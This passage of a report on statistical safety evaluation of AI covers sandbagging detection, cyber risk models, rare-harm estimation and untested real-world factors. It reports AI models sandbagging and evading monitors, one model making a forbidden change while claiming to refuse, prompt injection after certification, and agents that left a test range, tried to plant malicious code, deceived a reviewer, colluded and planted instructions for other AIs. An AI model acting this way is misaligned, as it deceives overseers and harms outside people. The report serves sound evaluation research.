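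### Planting an ability and looking for it

Researchers can measure *d*, the chance of exposing a hidden ability, by hiding one themselves, just as physicists add simulated events to their data to check a search. Mahran reviews several experiments in which researchers hid abilities this way.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting was enough to recover abilities on multiple-choice questions. They also altered a model internally to suppress its ability on a programming task, and only fine-tuning recovered it. Testers who used only prompts would have wrongly concluded that this model could not do the task.

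Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. A model that isn't sandbagging gets worse in a predictable way as the noise grows. A sandbagging model may improve, probably because the noise disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the ability. When the researchers instructed models to underperform, adding noise raised scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. If these were 17 independent cases, the method would miss at most 16% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The real limit is higher because results for the same model or the same benchmark are related.

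There is less evidence for cases where nobody told the model to underperform. Tice and colleagues told one model, Mistral Large, to do its best, but added a note that gave it an incentive to do badly. In two runs with noise, its accuracy on 30 maths problems rose from 66.6% to 100%. The researchers warn that noise may reveal less on harder tasks, where the ability may be fragile. That would be a serious weakness in testing for dangerous capabilities, which tend to involve hard tasks.

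Monitoring catches many sandbagging attempts but not all. Li and colleagues asked models to sandbag while another model read their reasoning and answers. Among the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor missed 2–6% when the models did not know about it and 16–36% when they did. The detection rate *d* for informed models was therefore 64–84%. At those rates, finding nothing would reduce an initial 10% suspicion of sandbagging to between 1.7% and 3.8%.

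These figures come from concealment that researchers asked for or trained in. Concealment that arose during ordinary training might be harder to find, or clumsier. A blind experiment would be more decisive. One team would prepare a set of models, some with a hidden ability and some without it, and a second team would try to tell them apart with different levels of access. Mahran explains that the models without the ability are essential because a method that treats every failure as concealment would flag all the weak models and miss a perfect imitator.

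Mahran also predicts that when concealment survives elicitation, more elicitation effort should not raise the detection rate, but better judgement by the evaluator can. Such an experiment could test this. If fine-tuning and noise exposed nearly every planted ability, including some that the first team had trained to resist these methods, a null result after both would be strong evidence that a model lacks abilities of that kind. If they missed many, developers would have little basis for an exclusion bound on a model that might sandbag.

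Researchers can only plant abilities that they know how to teach or already find in a model. They can measure how often testers uncover a known hacking technique or a standard laboratory skill, but not a way of making novel weapons that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's verdicts on CB-2 would therefore remain harder to check than a bound on what novices can do.

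## The view that threats need detailed risk models

Even if a bound on a system's success rate survives every doubt about elicitation and sandbagging, a decision maker still needs to know how many people will attempt an attack, how often they will try, and how much damage each success will do. Some researchers therefore want to model the whole path from attacker to damage, so that a test score becomes one input to an estimate of expected harm. Few such models exist, at least in public. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that without them developers struggle to design meaningful evaluations.

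### From benchmark scores to expected damage

The most fully described method comes from the organization SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four factors:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They begin by choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, they combine types of actor (from hobbyists to the most capable states), types of target and kinds of attack, which gives 560 combinations. They then drop the implausible ones and favour those that are common in historical data or that AI seems likely to change.

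Next they break each scenario into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker aims. They leave out any step whose failure would not stop the attack. They multiply the steps' conditional probabilities of success to get the probability that the whole attack succeeds. If either of two independent techniques would complete a step, the probability for that step is 1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that each technique succeeds.

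It is hard to know how finely to divide an attack. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But experts asked about one particular way into a network cannot allow for the other ways in, as they could if asked whether a state could get in at all. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same small step, so the product of their estimates may not correspond to any coherent attack.

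The modellers then use crime statistics and case studies to estimate every factor for a world without AI, and ask a specialist to review the estimates. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

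The risk model uses benchmarks to account for AI. Experts look at a benchmark task, assume it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, and estimate how likely a crime group with full access to that system would be to succeed at a given step. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve relating benchmark score to the probability of success. For each point on the curve, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss their answers as a group and estimate again.

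Finally, Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each answer. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of expected annual harm.

This matters because experts' uncertainty is often lopsided. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the fitted distribution has the mean

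μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where *m* is the most likely value and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest. If an expert thinks 100 attackers most likely but allows for anything from 50 to 1,000, the mean is 242. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were all this lopsided, expected harm would be 14 times the product of the best guesses.

### How far the experts disagreed

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, using two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. The best AI systems in late 2025 solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. At that level, the estimated harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios and rose most for amateur phishing.

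The estimated harm fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Part of the fall is probably an artefact, because the estimates with AI had narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowers their mean. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

People made the AI estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. Nine of the 43 specialists approached took part, and each had to make 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model prompted to answer as five different security experts.

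On the shared scenario, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if its estimates of actors, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, its estimate of total harm would be 37 times lower. The humans' actual estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

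The nine specialists also disagreed with each other, much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, so it was widest for the systems that forecasts are meant to cover, those more capable than any AI system that existed.

The experts' stated ranges were also an unreliable sign of how far their estimates were from the group's average. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges on the questions where their best guess was further from that average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, and another gave the same figure for every task, regardless of difficulty. Some of the disagreement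 may have arisen because experts understood the questions differently. In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a participant who uses the method reported that this often happens even with very narrow questions.

### A figure in dollars and a simpler trigger

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar model to look for thresholds that all developers could share. They calculate the harm that AI adds as

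ΔE = Σ (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* the chance of success and *h* the damage per success, with and without AI, summed over all kinds of attack. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion), and divide it among ten kinds of attack.

They then estimate how much damage Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public interface. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more with it, and damage of $4 million per success. They also assume that 60% of the additional attempts succeed, which is the model's completion rate on AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones". The added damage is then $12 billion a year. Over all ten kinds of attack, the total is $67.9 billion a year.

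Anterola and colleagues are open about how little supports most of these inputs. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, and describe the remaining values as their own illustrative estimates. Several features of the calculation show how much depends on them:

- Most of the total has nothing to do with the cyber range. If a model never completed it, the estimate would still be $49.9 billion, nearly all from phishing, fraud and simple malware.
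- The 60% success rate has a rival. Multiplying seven step probabilities, taken from Murray and colleagues' small-business scenario, gives 8.4% for the same quantity. Anterola and colleagues leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. The range has no active defenders, so 60% is probably too high for real companies.
- Only the additional attempts benefit from AI. If the existing 50,000 attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, instead of the assumed 50%, the formula would give $32 billion for ransomware against large companies instead of $12 billion.
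- Defenders get no benefit from AI. The $67.9 billion is about 14% of existing losses, so if defenders used AI to cut those losses by 14%, the net increase would be zero.

The model does let a developer calculate how good its safeguards must be. They would have to cut attackers' effective access to 1.5% of what a public interface allows to bring the added harm down to $1 billion a year, a reference point that Anterola and colleagues take from a California law on catastrophic incidents. Exclusion bounds don't give such a target, but the model's target has all the weaknesses of the $67.9 billion figure.

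Anterola and colleagues propose a far simpler threshold, under which a model needs stronger safeguards once it completes all of "The Last Ones" within a budget of 100 million tokens in any of a preset number of runs. They state the rule as a Clopper–Pearson lower limit above zero, which any single completion satisfies. They say the trigger would stand even if all the dollar figures changed, because it marks the point at which models first became able to carry out such an attack from start to finish.

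Outsiders can check this trigger with a count and a token budget. By AISI's counts, Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 set it off and Claude Opus 4.6 does not. But a model can fail ten runs and still be dangerous, so the number of runs matters as much as the rule. The trigger also can't be used to rank the models that set it off, so Anterola and colleagues propose further thresholds for finding new flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets.

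### Both approaches on one threat

Both approaches can handle the extortion of large companies by encrypting their files or threatening to publish them. Anterola and colleagues' inputs imply 7,500 additional attempts a year, with each success causing $4 million in harm. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected added harm is $30 billion × *p* a year.

Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its runs on the range. Anterola and colleagues treat a model with no completions as adding nothing to this kind of crime. A minimal threat model gives only an upper limit of 25.9% on *p*, which their formula converts to added harm of up to $7.8 billion a year. To show at 95% confidence that the harm is below $1 billion, a tester would have to lower the limit on *p* to 3.3%. That takes 89 failed runs, which would cost about $7,600 at the price AISI reported.

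Here the detailed model gives a reason for choosing a particular threshold, which the minimal model does not. The insider example used a threshold of a 10% chance that at least one attack succeeds. With 7,500 attempts a year, ruling out that chance would take more than 200,000 runs without a success. That threshold would also be strange for a crime that already succeeds thousands of times a year.

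The threshold depends heavily on its inputs, however. If AI doubled the number of attempts instead of adding 10%, the acceptable success rate would fall from 3.3% to 0.33%. Doubling is plausible, since Anterola and colleagues themselves warn that attacks running at machine speed could multiply the number of attempts. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* similarly objected that attacks would rise sharply once they became very profitable and that defenders who were losing money would respond. The SaferAI method covers neither effect well, because Murray and colleagues do not link the number of attackers to their chance of success and their cyber scenarios leave out new defences.

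The minimal model does not need these guesses because it only bounds how often one system takes over one kind of network. An outsider who doubts the bound can repeat the runs. But phishing and fraud do not require taking over a network. If Anterola and colleagues are even roughly right about where the money goes, a developer who tested only network intrusion would miss most of the harm.

### When to use which

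Detailed models work best for crimes that happen often. Analysts have records of attempts and losses, society already tolerates some successful crimes, and the decision is usually how much to spend on which safeguard. There is much less evidence about rare or new catastrophes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) observes that risk estimates for such events rest on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range. It also calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, so it only partly supports the minimal approach.

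Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their model to biological weapons but did not produce a number, because attacks are so rare and no validated test covers the whole path to an attack. An evaluator can still bound a single necessary step, such as laboratory work, without knowing how many people will try. A minimal model is therefore the better tool when one successful attack would be intolerable and experts agree on a step that no attacker can avoid.

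A detailed risk model can also be combined with an exclusion bound. GovAI models one narrow threat, worms that destroy data as WannaCry and NotPetya did. It identifies a bottleneck, which is developing exploits that spread without user action, give the attacker extensive control and work on widely used software. It also estimates attackers' willingness to use such worms and the damage they would cause. A tester could derive an exclusion bound for the bottleneck and use the other estimates to decide how strict the bound should be.

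A more detailed risk model does not resolve the sceptics' doubts about elicitation. Murray and colleagues assume the test scores are accurate. They expect that a parameter for the probability of weak elicitation or sandbagging would outweigh every other parameter, because it would lower the estimates in all scenarios at once.

Incident data could show whether to trust the detailed models. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and annual losses stay flat, part of the model is wrong. One of the SaferAI models predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks that both encrypt and steal files. Murray and colleagues think companies that track cybercrime should be able to detect this rise. Attributing it to AI would be harder, since AI systems and criminal methods change at the same time. Murray and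 colleagues therefore also want to publish predictions for controlled uplift trials before the trials take place.

Checks of this kind have to be done quickly. Anterola and colleagues put the best Cybench score at about 93% in July 2026, so the experts' curves for that benchmark are already near their upper end. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to update their threat models regularly, as attackers change how they use AI and the balance between attack and defence shifts.

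A minimal model is easier to refute. One well-documented attack would be enough if the attackers avoided the supposed bottleneck or overcame it with help from a system that had tested below the threshold. A few years without a successful attack would be much weaker evidence for the model, unless somebody also knew how many attackers had tried.

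## How much a run of failures proves about rare events

A short test proves little about an event that would seldom occur in it, just as a few years without an attack prove little about a kind of attack that would be rare anyway. Optimists and sceptics about exclusion bounds first disagree over such events. Someone who can send a model a million requests may need harmful help only once, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 can matter, yet at that rate a test with a few hundred requests will almost always find no harmful help. A tester can calculate before running the test how much such a result would show, so some critics go too far when they conclude that it is close to worthless.

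### The weight of a clean result

A *likelihood ratio* measures how much a result should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. The odds of danger after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from the company laboratory APIsec Research Labs, applies this to tests made of harmful requests. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of the requests and an acceptable model to a smaller share *rp*. If the requests are independent, a test with *n* requests and no harmful answers has the ratio

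Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

Kaur mostly sets *r* to one half, the improvement that developers most often claim.

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 1,000 and an acceptable model to 1 in 2,000, the dangerous model would get through all 520 without a harmful answer 59% of the time, and the acceptable one 77% of the time. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a ratio of 0.77, so someone who began with even odds should still put the chance that the model is dangerous at 44%. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result has a ratio of 0.07 and should cut that chance to 7%.

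For small *p*, the number of requests needed to reach a ratio τ is about

n ≈ ln(1/τ) / (p(1 − r))

so an event that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many requests. Kaur's exact figures for *r* = ½ are:

| Dangerous model's rate of harmful answers | Twofold update | Tenfold update | Hundredfold update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
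| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The size of the update a decision maker needs depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, release makes sense only once the odds of danger are below 1 to 100. A decision maker who starts from even odds would need a hundredfold update to get there.

Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the largest factor by which one result can shift belief within a fixed testing budget. A run with no harmful answers is the strongest evidence of safety that this kind of test can produce, so the budget limits how reassuring the test can be. With 100,000 requests, such a run can justify a twofold update only if the dangerous model's rate of harmful answers is above about 1.4 in 100,000. That threshold depends partly on comparing the dangerous model with one half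 as harmful. If the comparison is with a model that never gives a harmful answer, half as many requests are enough, and the threshold for 100,000 requests falls to 0.7 in 100,000, which hardly changes the conclusion.

A confidence limit stays valid however rare the event is. After 520 clean answers, a tester can exclude rates above 0.57% at 95% confidence, but this doesn't help a decision maker who worries about a rate of 1 in 10,000.

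Kaur also finds that at a rate of 1 in 100, an AdvBench run with no harmful answers carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a dangerous model with that rate should give about five harmful answers in 520. Kaur acknowledges that seeing only one is therefore evidence for the safer hypothesis. A single reproducible harmful answer also proves that the model can produce one, whereas a run without any can't rule that out.

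Kaur checked eight published test suites against these requirements. At a rate of 1 in 100, a tester needs 299 clean trials to keep the chance of passing a dangerous model below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are large enough. At 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000, but the largest suite has 2,100. Comparing two models takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the eight suites, the chance ranges from 15% to 59%. Kaur used only the suites' sizes and assumed rates, so the audit does not rank their quality. One of the suites, XSTest, measures something different, namely whether models refuse harmless requests.

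### When trials are not independent

The figures above are calculated as if every prompt were an independent trial. But test authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template.

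Suppose that AdvBench's 520 prompts came from 52 templates, with ten prompts each and a correlation of 0.1 within each template. The design effect would be 1.9, so the prompts would be worth about 274 independent ones. At a rate of 1 in 100, the clean result would then justify a fourfold update instead of nearly fourteenfold. Kaur calls substituting this smaller number a first-order approximation, but correlation certainly weakens the evidence, because it makes a dangerous model more likely to pass by luck.

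Attempts can also depend on each other when a failed attempt leaves the attacker with part of the work done. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four steps and a system that fails all ten test runs at each step. They count every try at a step as one attempt. From this record, they conclude with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task stays under 1% for at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the attacker keeps every completed step.

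The gap is so large because the two risks grow at different rates as the number of attempts increases. With a small success rate *p* at each step and *B* attempts, the chance of finishing is about B × p⁴ in the first case and (Bp)⁴/24 in the second. Doubling the attempts doubles the first and multiplies the second by 16. The first case applies to an insider who loses all access after every alarm, and the second is closer to the situation of one who keeps each stolen password. An evaluator who bounds a multi-step attack therefore has to state what the attacker loses after a failure. Both answers also assume that success at a step is never more likely than it was in the test, whatever has happened before, so a common cause of success across steps would invalidate them.

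### Tests that separate dangerous models from safe ones

Adding prompts is an inefficient way to gain evidence. Kaur's formula also works for interactive tests if the tester replaces *p* and *rp* with two other probabilities: q₁, the chance that the procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model, and q₀, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. The ratio for one clean run is then (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

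If a team of experts succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, it is one ninth as likely to fail against a dangerous model as against an acceptable one (0.1/0.9). A single failed run therefore gives 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, where each bit doubles the odds. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, AdvBench yields 0.38 bits, and a list of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to match the experts.

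A high success rate alone doesn't make a team's failures informative. If the experts also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed runs would give only 2.92 bits, less than one run by the first team. If they succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, their failures would give no information. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur did not measure them for any real team.

A capability test has an advantage here because a model that lacks the ability will rarely pass, so q₀ is close to zero and the ratio is about 1 − q₁. Sceptics focus their objections on q₁, which is how often the testers would bring out the ability if the model had it. Testers can estimate q₁ on a reference model known to have the ability, but the estimate will be too high if the model under test is sandbagging and the reference model is not.

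Testers also have to count runs properly. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each building on the last answer, has completed one run. A second run has to start afresh, ideally with a different expert.

### What repeated runs find

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, studied what evaluators miss when they run each task only once, as many do. Nine models worked on tasks in simulated business software, and a program compared the database before and after each run to detect irreversible damage. No model caused damage on every run of the same task. Across 13 pairings of a model with a task on which it sometimes caused damage, a single run caused none 80% of the time on average. For models that played no part in developing the test, the average was 57.5%, but that figure comes from five pairings, fewer than the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set.

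Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, a single run has an 84% chance of missing the problem, and an auditor needs 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%. That is practical for one task, but a test with hundreds of tasks would need thousands of runs. Concentrating the runs on a few tasks would make the overall rate harder to estimate. Khurdi found a correlation of about 0.21 between runs of the same task, which makes 16 runs of one task worth roughly as much for that estimate as one run each of four different tasks.

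Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain, so the 80% describes these tasks and not the work that agents usually do. Another finding applies more widely. In 12 of 16 runs of one task, Llama 3.3 70B made a forbidden change while stating that it had refused, so someone grading the transcripts would have recorded those 12 runs as clean.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B, a verdict based on one answer agreed with the majority of 20 answers 92.5% of the time. But a majority verdict describes typical behaviour, so a prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 20 tries would count as safe.

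Rarer events show up only in much larger samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, its answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Among 10,000 randomly sampled answers, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Errors by the automated judge could explain part of that rise. If the judge wrongly flagged harmless answers at a rate of one in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

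### Making the rare event common

Testers who can alter a model don't have to wait for the rare event. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more frequent, sample from this altered version, and correct for the change. If *p(x)* is the probability of an answer *x* from the original model and *q(x)* its probability from the altered one, the estimated rate of harm is

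(1/k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

over *k* sampled answers, where *h(x)* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that the altered model is a thousand times as likely to produce counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method, importance sampling, matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate how often a safety-trained model produces rare harmful outputs. They measure how safety training changed the probability of each next word, reverse that change, and exaggerate the reversal until harmful outputs become common. Then they extrapolate the rate back to the safety-trained model. In their main example, the harmful output is a line of code whose running time leaks information about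 a password-like secret. Two thousand ordinary runs typically contain no such line. With about 1,000 labelled runs, plus a scan that takes little compute and needs no labels, they could estimate rates down to 1 in 100,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of runs. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

Kaur's boundary does not apply to these methods, because it assumes independent draws at the original rate. But to use them, testers need the model's word probabilities, which outside evaluators often don't get, and have to know in advance what the harmful output looks like. The altered model must also go wrong in the same ways as the original. Reichherzer and colleagues found that importance sampling's estimates were sometimes far off for longer pieces of code, which can go wrong in several ways. Both teams worked with single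 answers or short pieces of code, so their success is weak evidence that the methods would work on long tasks such as AISI's 32-step attack.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer may want to know what will happen over millions of requests after testing a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in the test. For each request they estimate its *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that one request in *n* exceeds. They found that, for large *n*,

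−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + d × ln n

holds approximately, with constants *c* and *d* that they fit to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. In practice this means that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The logarithm of the probability is then multiplied by two thirds for each tenfold increase in the number of requests. If this pattern continues to 100,000 requests, the highest elicitation probability among them would be about 1.7%, although a developer who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly not have seen the behavior.

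Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of sampling answers and judging them. A smaller experiment with sampled answers also went well.

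A forecast of this kind can warn a developer that failures absent from a test will appear once the model handles more requests. It is weaker support for an exclusion bound, because a tenfold error matters a great deal there and nothing guarantees that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, and in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), estimates of severe overuse of computing resources varied substantially with the set of prompts. A rare-event rate therefore applies only to a particular model and a particular set of requests.

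### Narrow margins, late tests and later changes

As the difference to be detected shrinks, the number of trials needed rises faster if the event also happens for harmless reasons. In one simulation in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026), pairs of robots came too close to each other in about 45% of episodes without any attack. A tester would need at least 22,942 trials on average to distinguish that rate from one that is one percentage point higher, with small chances of error both ways. The simulation was limited to 40 trials. Halving the difference quadruples the number of trials needed, because the expected number of extra events grows in proportion to the number of trials, while random variation grows with its square root.

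Even a well-funded test programme may notice a dangerous ability late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, arrange tests along a single scale of danger and give each level *u* a sensitivity r(u), which describes how readily the tests there detect an ability that the system has. If the system has reached level *y* and the danger threshold is *y\**, the chance that no test detects the crossing is

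exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y\* to y

With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, a system one unit past the threshold goes undetected 61% of the time, and one five units past it 8% of the time. In one illustration, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises from just under 10% to about 40% when tests become sparse soon after the threshold. The numbers are invented, but METR had the same problem when the best models became too capable for most of its tasks. For a clean result to be informative, testers need many tests above the threshold as well as below it.

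Test results don't cover changes that happen after testing. Singh considers an attacker who leaves a system alone until it has passed testing and then interferes. Clean results are equally likely with and without such an attacker, so their likelihood ratio is exactly 1. In an experiment with a simulated banking assistant, the attacker inserted instructions into the data that the assistant read. After certification, the assistant violated security goals in 96 of 192 tasks when the attacker was active and in none of 191 when it was not. The certificate was still correct about the period it covered. Even without an attacker, updating the model after testing could also invalidate a bound.

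Singh proposes to keep counting violations after release and shut the system down when there are too many. This cut violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 planned tasks, even though the attacker could see the monitor's rule and its current reading. Much of the reduction came from stopping early, since the assistant carried out only about 12 of the 24 tasks. The monitor also has to detect some violations before it triggers a shutdown, so it offers little protection where the first one would be catastrophic.

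## What omitted real-world factors do to a bound

*Omitted factors* are features of the world that affect the harm but appear in neither the threat model nor the test. Interference after a test is one example. Others arise because a simulated network has no bystanders, a laboratory trial ends after a few weeks, and an attacker may have accomplices the testers didn't think of. An exclusion bound still holds if the omitted factor would have made the attack harder, because the real success rate is then lower than the tested one. If the factor would have made the attack easier, the upper limit may be too low.

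One way to write this is

p_real ≤ a × u + r

where *u* is the upper limit from the test, *a* is the combined effect of everything that helps or hinders the attacker on the tested route, and *r* is the chance of success by a route that the test did not contain.

Suppose 60 failed runs give a limit of 4.9%. If defenders would stop three out of four attacks that succeed in the test, and a larger budget would triple the attacker's success rate, then *a* is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and the limit on the tested route falls to 3.7%. This calculation requires the evaluator to know the size of both effects. If every omitted factor on the tested route hinders the attacker, however, the evaluator knows that *a* is below 1 without estimating any of them. The other term, *r*, is harder to deal with, because even ten thousand more failures on the tested route would not change it.

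### Which way the main omissions point

| Omitted factor | Usual effect on the threat | When the effect reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Active defenders | Lowers it | The attacker can deceive or manipulate them |
| Hands-on skill | Lowers it | The attacker hires someone who has it, and the test assumed a novice |
| Materials and equipment | Lowers it | The attacker has better equipment than the test provided |
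| Detection | Lowers it | Fear of it makes attackers choose a quieter route that nobody tested |
| Larger budgets | Raises it | Rarely; at worst the extra money is wasted |
| Human helpers | Raises it | A helper makes mistakes or reports the plan |
| Cooperating agents | Raises it | They duplicate work or expose each other |
| Internet access | Raises it | The traffic gives the attack away |
| Later tools | Raises it | Defenders gain more from them than attackers |
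| Unforeseen routes | Raises it | Never |

A bound that leaves out defenders, laboratory work, materials and detection can greatly overstate what an attacker could do. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only about one in twenty novices completed the core laboratory sequence, even with equipment and materials provided. A bound can understate the attacker's abilities by just as much if it leaves out factors that help the attacker. Better scaffolding made GPT-4 Turbo 14 times as successful on one benchmark, which would have exceeded almost any bound based on the earlier score.

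AISI's results on "Zero Energy", which has stronger security than "The Last Ones", don't show how much active defenders reduce the threat. "Stronger security" can mean systems that are harder to breach or people who hunt for intruders, and testers would have to vary these separately to learn how much each lowers the success rate.

While systems still fail on an undefended range, an evaluator can leave defenders out of an exclusion bound and make it only somewhat less tight. Bringing defenders in after a system has succeeded is riskier, because a developer who argues that real defenders would have stopped the system needs evidence about those defenders.

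### Agents that left the test range

AISI accidentally obtained some evidence about real defenders in July 2026, while comparing an old cyber range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as had been common practice in such tests. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the person reviewing it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

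AISI had assumed that agents would use the internet only to download tools. The range was supposed to contain the whole attack, but with internet access an agent could also try to reach its goal through people outside the range. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). These were only attempts, so they do not give a value for *r*, but they show that a capable agent may look for routes its testers left out. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models, and acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

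AISI had also assumed that the agents could solve the task as intended. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that every solution required going beyond the rules. This error explains only some of the misbehaviour, since agents in other runs misbehaved despite having the instructions they needed. The error still matters for a bound, because a run in which the agent sees no legitimate solution is poor evidence about whether it could have crossed the network.

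A further assumption was that the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and material it had left behind. The 122 runs therefore provided less information than 122 independent trials would have. The five other models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs. If those runs were independent, the upper limit on the models' average rate would be 6.6%, but independence is not guaranteed when agents can find what others have left behind.

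Defenders reduced the threat, as expected. A human reviewer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public, suspecting the code was malicious, opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being watchful. An attacker can also try more than one person. If each reviewer had an independent 90% chance of refusing, an agent that approached ten would have a 65% chance of finding at least one who accepted. Automated reviewers may not help, because the agent also tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow.

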